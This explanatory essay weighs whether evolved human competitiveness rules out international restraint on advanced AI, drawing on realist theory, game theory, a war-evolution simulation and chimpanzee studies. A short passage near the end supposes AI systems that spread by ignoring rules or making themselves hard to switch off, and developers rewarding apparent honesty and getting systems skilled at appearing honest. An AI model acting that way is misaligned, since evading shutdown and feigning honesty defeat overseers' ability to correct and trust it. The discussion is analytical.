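# Does Human Competitiveness Make International AI Restraint Impossible? The Biological Argument and Its Evidence

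## The argument that human nature rules out AI restraint

The biological-competition argument is the claim that evolved human competitiveness rules out any lasting international restraint on artificial intelligence. Restraint here means an agreement between states to slow, cap, pause or ban some development of advanced AI. Proponents argue from natural selection that animals that won contests for food, territory and mates left more offspring, that humans descend from the winners, and that the states humans run continue to compete in the same spirit. An agreement would require governments to give up an advantage, and proponents think no government will do so for long.

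People mostly make this argument in passing, in comment threads and conversation, but the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Bradley Thayer have developed a scholarly account of how evolution could lead states to seek power. The argument has mattered more in practice since September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said that development needed to slow down, as AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported.

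### Cutting one's own horns

A blunt version of the argument appeared in an online discussion of AI risk. A post suggested that rival states could prevent dangerous AI with the methods they use against nuclear proliferation, such as inspections and having their intelligence agencies watch each other. One commenter replied that the idea had no empirical or theoretical foundation, and cited gunpowder, greenhouse gases and virus research as evidence. A defender of agreements countered with leaded petrol, human genome editing and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer.

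The commenter rejected these examples because none had been an arms race. Leaded petrol harms the country that burns it, so a country has reason to drop it alone, and genome editing had stayed limited because the technology is difficult. The commenter asked whether any country had ever agreed to weaken itself against its rivals. The missile agreements between the United States and Russia might qualify, the commenter allowed, but they limited the number of weapons and not their quality, and had been a strategic disaster with regard to China. North Korea had built nuclear weapons anyway. The defender's position also seemed inconsistent to the commenter, because a country would not give up an AI that gave it a decisive edge. The commenter concluded that the defender was "trying to modify evolution."

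The question about horns is fair and sets a useful standard. States often drop useless or self-destructive technologies, so such cases are weak evidence of restraint. A better test is whether a state has given up a weapon or technology it believed was useful. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* wanted a stronger example, a moratorium on nuclear arms before the powerful nations had "doomsday sized arsenals". Strong states making the bomb expensive for weak ones did not meet the commenter's standard.

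Any state that keeps an arms agreement presumably sees some benefit in keeping it, and a determined sceptic can always say afterwards that the weapon it gave up was useless anyway. If that were enough to dismiss a case, no case could ever count as evidence of restraint. The test has to be whether the state's leaders and soldiers believed the weapon was useful when they gave it up.

The metaphor's history does little to support the commenter's side, because Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, used it in the Taipei Times (2009) to argue for regulation. A mutation for larger antlers helped an individual male elk beat other males. As the mutation spread, every male ended up with a rack that can span more than 1.5 metres and often proves fatal when predators chase him into dense woods. Only relative size matters in a fight, so if male elk could vote to halve their antlers, they would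 have compelling reasons to do so. Frank wrote that humans "can and do" make such rules, and gave steroid bans in sport and limits on working hours as examples.

Slate's *Libertarians With Antlers* (2011) objected that Frank's biology is wrong. Frank wanted to distinguish wasteful contests over rank from competition that benefits everyone, but natural selection makes no such distinction, because running speed in gazelles is as much a relative advantage as antler size in elk. This objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine Frank's main point that people, unlike elk, can make agreements. The real weakness is that Frank's examples involve an authority that can punish competitors who cheat, and no such authority exists over the United States and China.

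Wade's *Extravagant Results of Nature's Arms Race* reports on a review of animal weapons by the biologist Douglas Emlen and describes many contests between horned animals as marked by "restraint rather than carnage", with large weapons signalling a male's quality. Geerat Vermeij, who studies the arms race between molluscs and their predators, told The New York Times that he doubted whether harmful weapons turn into display weapons; crabs lose claws in a quarter of their fights. Even if Emlen is right, his review offers treaty-makers limited reassurance, because these animals hold back from using their weapons while the weapons keep growing, and a treaty on advanced AI would have to stop the growth.

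### The case for a treaty

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took a very different view of what states can do as a panellist at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), held on 17 March. The "it" is superintelligence, which Soares defined as AI better than the best humans at every mental task. He told the audience that the world could keep self-driving cars and AI for drug discovery, and could argue separately about autonomous weapons. He said it needed to stop only the race to build ever smarter systems that nobody understands, which "would be easier than nuclear arms control". He hoped that by 2030 leaders would be putting a treaty in place.

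Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who moderated, sided with him at the end. Tyson argued that during the Cold War both sides came to see that a nuclear attack would bring a reply that killed everyone, and that this knowledge of mutual assured destruction "brought people to the table". He expected the same to happen as the dangers of superintelligence became more real. He granted that treaties were not perfect, but called for one under which no one builds superintelligence.

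A skeptic could reply that the Cold War agreements came after both superpowers had large arsenals, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to come before anyone had built it, while people still disagreed about the danger. Soares's comparison is also open to dispute. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cited an expert who thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties.

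In the transcript of the American Museum of Natural History panel, the speakers discuss competition between companies, and none of them argues from evolved competitiveness. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that AI models last only three or four months because the companies are so competitive, and Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California blamed early releases on "an enormous corporate race". Soares described people at the laboratories who think the technology may well kill everybody but carry on because they trust themselves more than the next person. They race because others are racing, which is different from having an inborn urge to win.

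### Four premises and their tests

Spelled out, the biological-competition argument needs four premises.

1. Humans have an evolved competitive disposition, a tendency to seek resources, rank or power over others.
2. This disposition governs what states do.
3. It defeats agreements even when all sides would gain from them.
4. AI offers no exception.

Few people deny that humans have some competitive disposition. They disagree about how strong it is and what triggers it, which matters because circumstances may trigger or suppress a disposition but not a fixed instinct. Evidence that groups fight over rank and territory in every kind of society and in closely related species, including where resources are plentiful, would support the biological argument. Evidence that neighbouring groups lived for generations without raiding each other, or that violence rises and falls with conditions, would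 count against a fixed instinct.

Evolution may also have given humans motives that work against competitiveness. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, follows the biologist E. O. Wilson in describing two kinds of selection. Selection between individuals favours people who look after themselves, while selection between groups favours people who make sacrifices for their tribe. On this account, humans have both sets of motives, which are in permanent conflict. If Goertzel is right, an appeal to evolution can't by itself settle whether AI restraint is possible. His account offers treaty advocates only limited support, however, because devotion to one's own tribe can make it harder to bargain with another.

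The argument is much weaker when it moves from people to states. A state acts through ministries, budgets, legislatures and armies, and any of these can block or redirect what a leader wants. Proponents would have a stronger case if they could show that leaders' appetite for dominance predicts their countries' conduct after accounting for the threats those countries face, or that states give up safe gains to outrank a rival. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and have since become close allies. Human biology did not change over that period, so it cannot by itself explain the change in conduct, although it might explain why rivalry remains possible.

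The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is easy to test badly. A broken treaty is not enough to support it. States also break agreements because they suspect cheating, because the terms were unfair, or because a new government sees its interests differently, and none of this requires an evolved drive. A case would support the premise if the parties could check on each other, expected to gain from the agreement, and still wrecked it for the sake of superiority. Conversely, one well-documented case of costly restraint that lasted is enough to show that competitiveness does not always prevent restraint.

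The premise that AI is no exception depends on which precedents apply to it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a treaty, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, but warns that these precedents do not make its proposal normal. AI could prove harder to restrain than any of these if it promises a larger advantage and violators can avoid detection, or easier if states come to believe that it endangers whoever builds it. The premise would hold if states kept developing AI even when convinced that success would destroy them. It would fail if governments accepted and kept to real limits on advanced AI that required them to give something up.

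### Impossible, rare, hard or short-lived

Arguments that AI restraint is impossible often support only the weaker claim that it is unlikely. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* conceded that a pause is possible, in the sense that all parties could inexplicably act against their own interests, just as Saudi Arabia could read the news on climate change and decide to pump no oil in ten years' time. The commenter put the probability at "approximately 0". This estimate is a forecast, and it should change with evidence about what governments take their interests to be.

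Each version of the conclusion needs different evidence. A single good counterexample disproves the claim that restraint requiring sacrifice is impossible. Testing the claim that such restraint is rare means counting cases, including those in which states never tried it. The claim that it is hard concerns the conditions it depends on and what states must give up, and restraint can be hard and still happen when enough people want it badly enough. If the claim is that restraint is short-lived, a limited period may still be enough. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, suggests that eighty years without superintelligence, about as long as nuclear weapons have existed, "might well be enough".

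Effort spent on restraint is wasted if restraint is impossible, but it may decide the outcome if restraint is merely hard. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes the second view. He works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he is fairly pessimistic about international restraint. He nonetheless complains that opponents of restraint who admit that humanity's survival might require it are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in the cases where it does.

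### Human nature or the situation of states

Another argument for pessimism needs no theory of human nature. Scholars of international relations use the word anarchy to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements, rather than chaos. A state has no police to call when another state breaks a promise, so it must provide for its own safety. This creates the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Suppose a country builds a ring of missile batteries to protect its capital. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the missiles will stay defensive, so it builds its own. Both countries have spent money without becoming safer, even though they only wanted to be left alone.

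A structural explanation attributes rivalry to the situation rivals are in, whatever the nature of the people involved. The columnist Mohamed Chebaro described this situation for AI: "One country's slowdown is another's chance to catch up" (Chebaro, in *Man versus machine in the age of AI*). Even governments made up entirely of good people would have this worry if they could not see what the others were doing.

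Two simple games show how much the outcome depends on the situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two sprinters deciding whether to use steroids face this problem. Doping gives each an edge if the other stays clean and prevents certain defeat if the other dopes. So both dope, and they damage their health without gaining an edge.

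In a stag hunt, cooperation is each side's best reply to cooperation, and defection its best reply to defection. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts. Either can leave to catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but safer meal. A hunter who trusts his partner has no reason to leave, and one who doubts him does. With made-up numbers for how much each player values the result, the games look like this:

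| What the players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 4 each |
| One defects alone | 4 for the defector, 0 for the other | 3 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Both defect | 1 each | 2 each |

If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, then in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation is worth 3*p* on average and defection is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Defection is always worth more, however much one player trusts the other. In the stag hunt, cooperation is worth 4*p* and defection is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so cooperation is worth more once *p* exceeds two thirds. Anything that raises a player's confidence past that point, such as a reliable inspection, makes cooperation the sensible choice.

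*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tries to prove that AI restraint is impossible from the strategic structure of the race alone. Rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate, because cheating now forfeits the benefits of cooperating later. The essay argues that an AI race may not offer those repeated chances, since the first state past some threshold of capability could force the others to give in. It also argues that inspectors could not tell forbidden research from ordinary work until someone had crossed that threshold. A state that cannot estimate the chance of secret cheating should then compare what it would most regret under each choice: permanent subordination if it pauses and a rival does not, or sanctions or military strikes if it cheats and gets caught. On this reasoning, the state cheats however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

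A reader replied that a party that cheats may also lose if nobody can control what it has built, and that limits on chip factories and giant data centres would be easy enough to check. The author rejected the point about verification, since a breakthrough might need less computing power than expected, but conceded that the model assumes a prize worth having. If winning might bring catastrophe, the prize becomes a gamble. This concession seriously weakens the proof, which was supposed to hold at any level of danger.

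If Anyone Builds It rests its whole case for a treaty on this point. It concedes that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. At those odds, a government that weighs expected gains against expected losses will race if it rates the death of everyone as less than nineteen times as bad as the prize is good. But the book holds that building superintelligence would be suicide, and leaders who agreed would gain nothing by building it, whatever their rivals did. If leaders see the danger as somewhere between these two cases, they may be in a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if confident that the others would too. Whether leaders race therefore depends largely on how dangerous they believe superintelligence is, and Soares himself told the museum audience that people in Washington "are not spooked".

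The biological and structural explanations can lead to the same gloomy forecast, which is probably why people conflate them, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is anarchy, the remedy is to change what states know about each other and what they gain by cheating. The central problem then becomes verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Carlsmith sees some leverage in the narrow supply chain for the computing power that frontier AI needs, and much less in monitoring research on better algorithms. The supplement to Soares's book also proposes enforcement, by military force if necessary. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a freeze fails as soon as one party suspects another, and recommends looking instead for restraints that benefit each state regardless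 of what the others do.

None of this would help much if the problem were an evolved desire for superiority. Leaders who wanted to be ahead for its own sake would break an agreement even with proof that the other side was keeping it, and they would use better inspections only to learn how far ahead they could get. Remedies would instead have to change who reaches high office, what makes a rival look like an enemy, and whether a country can win prestige without building the most powerful AI. The best cases for distinguishing the two explanations are therefore those in which each side could clearly see what the other was doing.

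## Evolutionary theory: from natural selection to the conduct of states

The most developed version of the biological argument uses the structural argument's description of states. In his theory of offensive realism, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer assumes that states live under anarchy, that every great power can do the others some military harm, and that none can be sure what the others intend. He also assumes that great powers want above all to survive and that they pursue this goal rationally. He concludes that they will fear one another, rely on themselves for protection and gather as much power as they can, because only a hegemon, a state that dominates all the others, can be certain of its safety. Johnson and Thayer, in *The evolution of offensive realism* (2016), largely accept this description of states but argue that the cause is natural selection, which gave human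 beings the same three tendencies long before any state existed.

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, traced power politics to a human desire to dominate, but he never explained where the desire came from or how to test for it. In 1979, Kenneth Waltz avoided this problem by attributing power politics to anarchy instead. He also thought a state could have too much power, because its neighbours would combine against it. On that view, even a selfish state has a reason to stop arming at some point. Thayer (2000), in *Bringing in Darwin*, returned to human nature and offered evolution as the scientific basis realism had lacked. The 2016 article combines that proposal with Mearsheimer's more pessimistic theory.

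### How selection might favour power-seeking

Johnson and Thayer begin their argument in the Pleistocene, the period from about two million to 10,000 years ago, when humans lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers with no government. A band that ran short of something could use less of it, find a substitute, or get more from outside its territory by migrating, trading, stealing or fighting. But nobody can drink much less water for long. If the surrounding land was barren or its owners hostile, and the band had nothing to trade, attacking a neighbour's spring might have been less dangerous than staying put. Johnson and Thayer claim only that fighting helped often enough, over a very long time, for selection to favour people who were prepared to do it, not that it was usually the best choice.

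Johnson and Thayer match each of Mearsheimer's three patterns to an evolved trait. Self-help corresponds to egoism, which evolved because animals that neglect their own survival leave fewer descendants. But an animal can also pass on its genes by helping relatives, who carry many of the same ones. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would give his life for two brothers or eight cousins, because a brother shares half of one's genes and a cousin an eighth. Cooperation between unrelated people can evolve too, but Johnson and Thayer think it lasts only where the helper gets something back, such as a returned favour or a better reputation.

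Fear of other states corresponds to a bias against outsiders. Shunning a friendly stranger means missing a possible exchange, while trusting a hostile one may be fatal. If misplaced trust were, hypothetically, a hundred times as harmful as a missed exchange, avoiding strangers would be the better strategy even when only one in fifty was hostile. Selection can therefore produce people who are more suspicious than the facts warrant.

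The pursuit of power corresponds to dominance, the drive for a rank that gives first access to food, allies and mates. Johnson and Thayer also report, citing Anthony Lopez and other researchers, that men tend to want to get ahead of others, whereas women tend to be content to do well even if others do equally well. The desire to get ahead matters most for AI restraint, because someone who cares about the gap between himself and his rival may turn down an agreement that would benefit both.

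The more competitive a player is, the surer he must be of his partner before he cooperates. In the stag hunt set out earlier, a player who cares only about his own result should cooperate once the chance *p* that the other will cooperate exceeds two thirds. Suppose he also adds to his own result *w* times his lead over the other player. With the same payoffs, cooperation is then worth 4*p* − 3*w*(1 − *p*) and defection is worth (3 + 3*w*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so he should cooperate only if *p* exceeds 2/3 + *w*. If *w* is 0.2, he has to be about 87 percent sure that the other will cooperate. If *w* is one third or more, he has no reason to prefer cooperation even when he is certain the other will cooperate.

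So competitiveness rules out cooperation in this game only above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, more competitive players need more assurance before they cooperate. Johnson and Thayer call the desire to dominate a statistical tendency that need not appear in every person or situation. They offer no measure of it that would show whether national leaders fall above or below such a threshold.

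### What the theory adds to offensive realism

Johnson and Thayer trace offensive realist behaviour to these traits. They write that the anarchic state system is not required for it, "only humans are", and that anarchy merely removes the constraints. They would extend the theory to civil wars, election campaigns, commercial companies and wars fought long before modern states appeared.

Johnson and Thayer acknowledge that their theory and Mearsheimer's both predict that states will want all the power they can get. A government that builds up its arsenal is therefore equally strong evidence for both theories, and anyone who wants to know whether biology explains the behavior has to look for cases where the two theories' predictions differ.

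In Mearsheimer's theory, leaders may pursue power only because their country's safety requires it, whereas Johnson and Thayer expect leaders to like power for itself. They also think evolution can explain why states sometimes start wars that damage their own interests, which is hard to explain if states are rational. An impulse that helped a small band may lead to disaster among mass societies with modern weapons, a problem they call evolutionary mismatch. Since they regard egoism, dominance and group bias as mainly male traits, they predict that governments with more women would show less of this behaviour.

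These predictions are too loose to settle much, and it is unclear what pattern of events would count against the theory. If a state attacks when it can win, Johnson and Thayer can say that evolved aggression responds to opportunity, and if it attacks when it is bound to lose, they can cite evolutionary mismatch. They add that women in power might behave like men, either because politics selects women with similar personalities or because anarchy forces the behaviour on them. They also treat both the effort needed to sustain international institutions and the failure of those institutions as evidence of how strong the opposing tendencies are.

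Their explanation of why evolution produces the same three traits that Mearsheimer attributes to states also supports the rival view. They compare the match to convergence in biology, in which similar traits evolve separately because they solve a common problem, as wings did in birds and bats. By the same reasoning, states might become fearful and self-reliant because anarchy rewards those traits, as Mearsheimer argues, whatever their leaders are like by nature.

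Johnson and Thayer do not claim that conflict is inevitable. They stress that the same traits can produce cooperation and alliances, since an ally is often the best protection against an enemy. They describe their message as optimistic, on the grounds that peace efforts often fail because people have too rosy a view of human nature and get the incentives wrong. But they also argue that extensive cooperation between states often depends on a hegemon willing to sustain it, and breaks down quickly once core security is at risk. They would presumably expect a treaty on AI to be very hard to achieve. Still, the online commenter who accused a defender of such agreements of trying to modify evolution claimed more than the leading scholars of the subject do.

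### Why generosity and hostility might evolve together

War seems hard to explain by natural selection, because a warrior risks his life for benefits that go mostly to other people. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) offered an explanation based on what they call parochial altruism, a willingness to bear costs for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders. They used a computer simulation to test whether this combination could have spread among early humans even though each trait is a disadvantage to the person who has it.

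Everyone in the simulation inherits two traits, which make them either altruistic or not and either tolerant or parochial. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Parochial people are hostile to other groups and forgo the gains that tolerant people get from dealing with them peacefully. Of the four possible types, only parochial altruists fight, because fighting takes both hostility to outsiders and a willingness to risk death for one's companions.

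*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, a companion document, lists the rules step by step. The program creates 20 groups of 26 people, all of them tolerant non-altruists at the start, and runs for 50,000 generations. Random mutations introduce the other types. In every generation, each group meets another. The chance that the meeting turns hostile is one minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war is the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, so groups with equal shares do not fight.

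Suppose one group has 50 percent parochial altruists and 40 percent tolerant people, while the other has 20 percent and 70 percent. Their meetings turn hostile 72 percent of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.7), and 30 percent of hostile meetings lead to war. The group with more fighters wins 65 percent of these wars and draws the rest. Each fighter on either side has a 14 percent chance of dying. If one group wins, each surviving member of the losing group has a further 75 percent chance of dying, and the winners' children replace the dead.

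Within a group, altruism and parochialism are both handicaps. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share, so he gets back less than a tenth of what he gave up. A parochial person misses the gains from peaceful contact with outsiders. Neither trait helps in war without the other, because selfish xenophobes won't risk death for the rest of their group and tolerant altruists don't want to fight.

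A group with many parochial altruists can win wars and settle its neighbours' land with its own children. Wars break out between unequal groups, so parochial altruists mostly fight groups that have fewer of them, and the group members who benefit from victory tend to share their traits. These gains are enough to offset the traits' disadvantage within the group. An individual fighter would still expect to leave more descendants if he were tolerant or selfish.

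The population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the warlike condition, about two thirds of people are parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings between groups are hostile. In the peaceful one, the figures are 4 percent and about a quarter. The population can switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and it also switches back. War kills 3.6 percent of people per generation in the warlike condition, less than a third of Choi and Bowles's estimate for early humans, which draws on archaeology and studies of small-scale societies. Larger groups and more migration make both warfare and parochial altruism less common because they reduce the differences between groups.

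The same inherited possibilities and rules also support long periods of peace in the simulation, which counts against the view that competition among our ancestors leaves only one possible outcome. The people who prosper in those periods are selfish and tolerant, and they keep the peace because they gain from dealing with other groups. An AI treaty would likewise have to rely on mutual advantage. The comparison is limited, though, because the simulated groups never make promises or hide weapons, and their population changes through births and deaths over thousands of years, which is far too slow to explain any change in foreign policy.

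The model also shows only that such traits could have evolved. Choi and Bowles state that they have no evidence that the genes in their model exist, or that genes could control behaviour as complex as helping and killing. They add that teaching and other social influences can readily redirect or even override human parochialism.

Later scholars have been more critical of the model. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, write that most scholars now consider its biological reading implausible, because critics rejected several assumptions that tied it to prehistoric conditions. Böhm and colleagues see more promise in a cultural reading, in which people's preferences shift within a lifetime or a few generations, although their own tests of the model's predictions gave mixed results. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*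 says the role of group conflict in the evolution of human cooperation is debated, and names shared care of the young and the need to forage together as rival explanations.

Johnson and Thayer cite the simulation in support of an evolved bias against outsiders, but it depends on selection between groups, which they doubt has shaped human genes. They add that if such selection did occur, it would make people kinder only within their groups and would make relations between groups worse.

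### Conditional traits and the quarrel over instinct

People inherit the ability to tan, but whether they tan depends on how much sun they get. Aggression may work in a similar way. If an animal gains 2 units from winning a fight and loses 6 from being beaten, fighting benefits it on average only when its chance of winning is above 75 percent. An animal that attacks everyone will lose an average of 2 units in every even fight, and over many generations it will leave fewer descendants than one that fights only when its odds are good enough. Selection should therefore favour a rule for judging when to fight over a constant urge to fight. As Johnson and Thayer note, chimpanzees fit this pattern, attacking when they outnumber their rivals and retreating when they are outnumbered.

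Johnson and Thayer's main defence is that human behaviour is "contingent, not fixed", and that threats and scarcity bring out egoism, dominance and group bias. They think these traits are more subdued in the peaceful democracies of Western Europe, at least while the United States provides for the region's security. They also suggest that people could design institutions that encourage cooperation.

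If these traits depend on circumstances, a treaty that changes the circumstances could change how people behave. But Johnson and Thayer think international anarchy brings out the worst of them. A rule that favours attacking the weak would also be dangerous if one country pulled far ahead of the others in AI, because such a lopsided advantage would trigger it.

The best-known scientific protest against explaining war by instinct is the *Seville Statement on Violence* of 1986. More than twenty scholars from different disciplines produced it, according to Ramirez's *Why a Statement on Violence?*, and UNESCO endorsed it three years later. In each of its five propositions, the signatories begin by calling a claim about violence "scientifically incorrect".

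One of these claims is that war comes from instinct or from any single motivation. The signatories replied that emotional factors had become less important as modern warfare developed. They accepted that people have the neural equipment for violence but denied that it is activated automatically, because higher brain processes filter what people perceive before they act on it. This position is compatible with an evolved trait that depends on circumstances. The signatories and Johnson and Thayer agree on the narrow point that war does not come from a fixed instinct.

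The Seville Statement says that violence is neither "in our evolutionary legacy nor in our genes", while Johnson and Thayer call aggression an adaptation for acquiring and securing resources. The version of the statement printed as *Manifeste sur la violence* (1986) argues that humans did not inherit from animals a tendency to make war, on the grounds that scientists had reported only a few cases of organised groups destroying others of their own species. Later reports of lethal raids by chimpanzees have made that argument harder to sustain.

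The signatories probably claimed more than they needed to. According to Ramirez, their main message is that war is avoidable and that people can tame aggressiveness. Both claims could be true even if evolution left humans with a tendency to fight, and an AI treaty requires no stronger claim.

### From persons to states

Johnson and Thayer give four reasons to expect human traits to affect what states do. Governments reflect their citizens' preferences to some extent, and people design and run the bureaucracies. Leaders make the important strategic choices, even where other institutions limit them. And deciding in groups may strengthen these traits, particularly in groups of men, whom Johnson and Thayer consider especially prone to dominance and aggression.

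They also argue that leaders are not typical people. Ambitious people seek high office, and strong candidates tend to beat hesitant ones. Competing for office trains them to look after their own interests. Once in power, leaders tend to listen to hawkish advisers, and power inflates their sense of their own importance. A sceptic could therefore accept that leaders crave dominance while doubting that most people do.

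The claim that states compete because ambitious people win office is the best part of the case, because it does not require everyone to be competitive by nature. It also weakens the appeal to a universal human nature. A state's behavior would then depend heavily on how it chooses its leaders and who can overrule them, and those arrangements differ widely between countries. A leader who craves status might also seek it by brokering a famous treaty.

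None of the four reasons shows how large the effect is. Johnson and Thayer concede that many things come between a leader and a state's conduct, and argue only that leaders still have some effect. They are surely right, but the biological-competition argument holds only if leaders' competitiveness outweighs any fear of the technology and any gain from an agreement in every case that matters.

### Can a constant explain change?

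In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz had already raised the general objection that the history of France and Germany illustrates. An essay on E-International Relations, a website about world politics, summarizes it as "one cannot explain both war and peace by arguing that man is wicked", so something else must have changed between war and peace.

Waltz looked for the cause of war in the circumstances in which people and states act. In the introduction to *Man, the State, and War*, he credits the philosopher Rousseau with breaking cleanly from attempts to explain people's behaviour in society by their animal passions or their reason. Rousseau thought that people were naturally neither good nor bad, and that society could both degrade them and make them moral. Waltz took a similar approach to international politics, and in a later preface he called the system of states "the framework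 of state action".

The objection that a constant cannot explain change works against a fixed instinct, but it also works against anarchy. There was no world government during the wars of the past few centuries or during the long stretches of peace between them, so anarchy alone cannot explain why war occurs at some times and not others. In his later work Waltz added a variable, the distribution of power, and argued that a world with two dominant powers is more stable than one with several. Johnson and Thayer can similarly argue that the disposition stays the same while the level of threat rises and falls, and that the two together produce war at some times and peace at others.

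A constant human trait can also limit what is possible. The need for sleep doesn't explain why an army attacked on a particular day, but no general can plan a campaign in which soldiers go without it. Competitiveness might limit treaties similarly. It might, for example, prevent governments from ever keeping an agreement that depends on trust alone, or one that leaves a great power permanently inferior to its rival.

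This is the most defensible form of the biological argument, and it is much weaker than the claim that lasting restraint is impossible. To support that claim, proponents would have to show that human competitiveness rules out every workable agreement on AI, including those with inspections and equal terms. The evolutionary theories don't establish this. In Johnson and Thayer's account, cooperation depends on circumstances, and in the Choi and Bowles simulation, peace can last for thousands of years. Finding where the limit lies requires evidence of how states have behaved.

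### Selection without instinct

Another evolutionary argument does not depend on human psychology. Natural selection requires only that things differ from one another, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some versions spread faster than others. Companies can meet these conditions just as animals can.

Suppose that several AI companies differ only in how long they test a model before release. The one that tests least reaches the market first and wins customers and investment. Others copy it or go out of business. After a few rounds, the industry is full of companies that test very little. This doesn't require anyone to want power, and it can happen even if every manager is cautious and would have preferred to wait. The same process could act on the AI systems themselves, if the ones that spread most widely were those that got results by ignoring rules or by making themselves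 difficult to switch off.

The argument is less convincing for states. Selection works quickly when there are many competitors and the losers disappear, but there are only about two hundred states, and they rarely die. According to the E-International Relations essay, many have long histories, and those that fail are exceptions. Governments copy one another's successful policies, which could take the place of death and reproduction. But they copy deliberately, with some idea of where a policy will lead, and they can copy restraint as well as aggression.

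A further difficulty is that AI development looks more like domestication than like selection in the wild. Wolves evolved by natural selection, but people bred dogs from them by deciding which animals to keep. Developers likewise decide what to train an AI system to do, customers decide whether to buy it, and governments can forbid its sale. All of them can plan ahead, unlike natural selection. A system that frightened its users would be a poor candidate for copying, just as a sheepdog that killed sheep would be a poor candidate for breeding.

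The comparison is only partly reassuring. Breeders can judge only what they see, so they can select for a trait by accident. Similarly, a developer who rewards a system for appearing honest may end up with one that is good at appearing honest. Human foresight also helps only if people can act on it, and competition can prevent that. Some dogs can hardly breathe because buyers liked flat faces, and a breeder who refused to produce them would have lost sales to one who didn't.

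But competing breeders can agree on rules, and so can companies and governments. If a rule shut down every company that skipped its safety tests, selection would favour the companies that complied. This would work only if inspectors caught most of the cheats. If they caught only the clumsy ones, selection would favour companies that were good at hiding their violations.

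## Evidence from primates, archaeology and small-scale societies

If natural selection favoured people who competed in groups, there should be signs of it in other apes, in prehistoric skeletons and in societies without governments. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* breaks the usual argument into four claims: chimpanzees attack members of neighbouring groups, chimpanzees are a good guide to the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, recent hunter-gatherers also attacked their neighbours, and recent hunter-gatherers are a good guide to how people lived in the late Pleistocene. Only the first claim is relatively uncontroversial.

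### The Ngogo chimpanzees

The best-documented attacks took place at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where researchers have followed a large community of chimpanzees since 1995. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) report in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* that members of this community killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008. Thirteen of the victims lived to the northeast. In 2009 the community moved into land the victims had used and enlarged its territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 percent. Johnson and Thayer open their article with this campaign because it reminds them of how states behave according to offensive realism.

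Selection favours killing only if the killers leave more surviving offspring as a result. To look for this effect, Wood and colleagues compared the three years before the expansion with three years after it, allowing eight months for pregnancies to run their course. Females gave birth to 15 infants in the earlier period and 37 in the later one. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41 percent to 8 percent. At the later rates, a female who lived to 50 could expect to raise 7.4 offspring to age three, up from 2.2 at the earlier rates. Males did nearly all the killing, and they shared in the gain because they fathered all the community's infants.

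The proportion of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion, which suggests that more abundant fruit didn't cause the improvement. But the evidence comes from one community and one expansion, with no comparison group. The small number of infants also makes the estimate of how much their survival improved very imprecise. Wood and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happened in human evolution.

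The same community later split, after growing to between 150 and 200 animals, according to Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026). *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that two clusters began to separate in 2015 and had become distinct groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of the western group killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants from the other group. Several adult males who may have linked the clusters had died the year before the separation began, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence*.

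Researchers think such a split may happen only once in 500 years. They had seen one possible case before, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, when males of one faction killed an adult female and all six males of the other, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. But people had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, so some primatologists doubted that the split was natural. In Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, Aaron Sandel said Ngogo was the first definite case of a chimpanzee civil war, but he cautions against the term in the University of Arizona's account.

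An inborn hostility to strangers can't explain these killings, because the attackers had lived alongside the adults they killed. The boundary between friend and enemy moved within a few years, in animals with no religion, language or flag to mark it. The case supports the view that violence between groups has old roots, but it also shows that who counts as an enemy can change.

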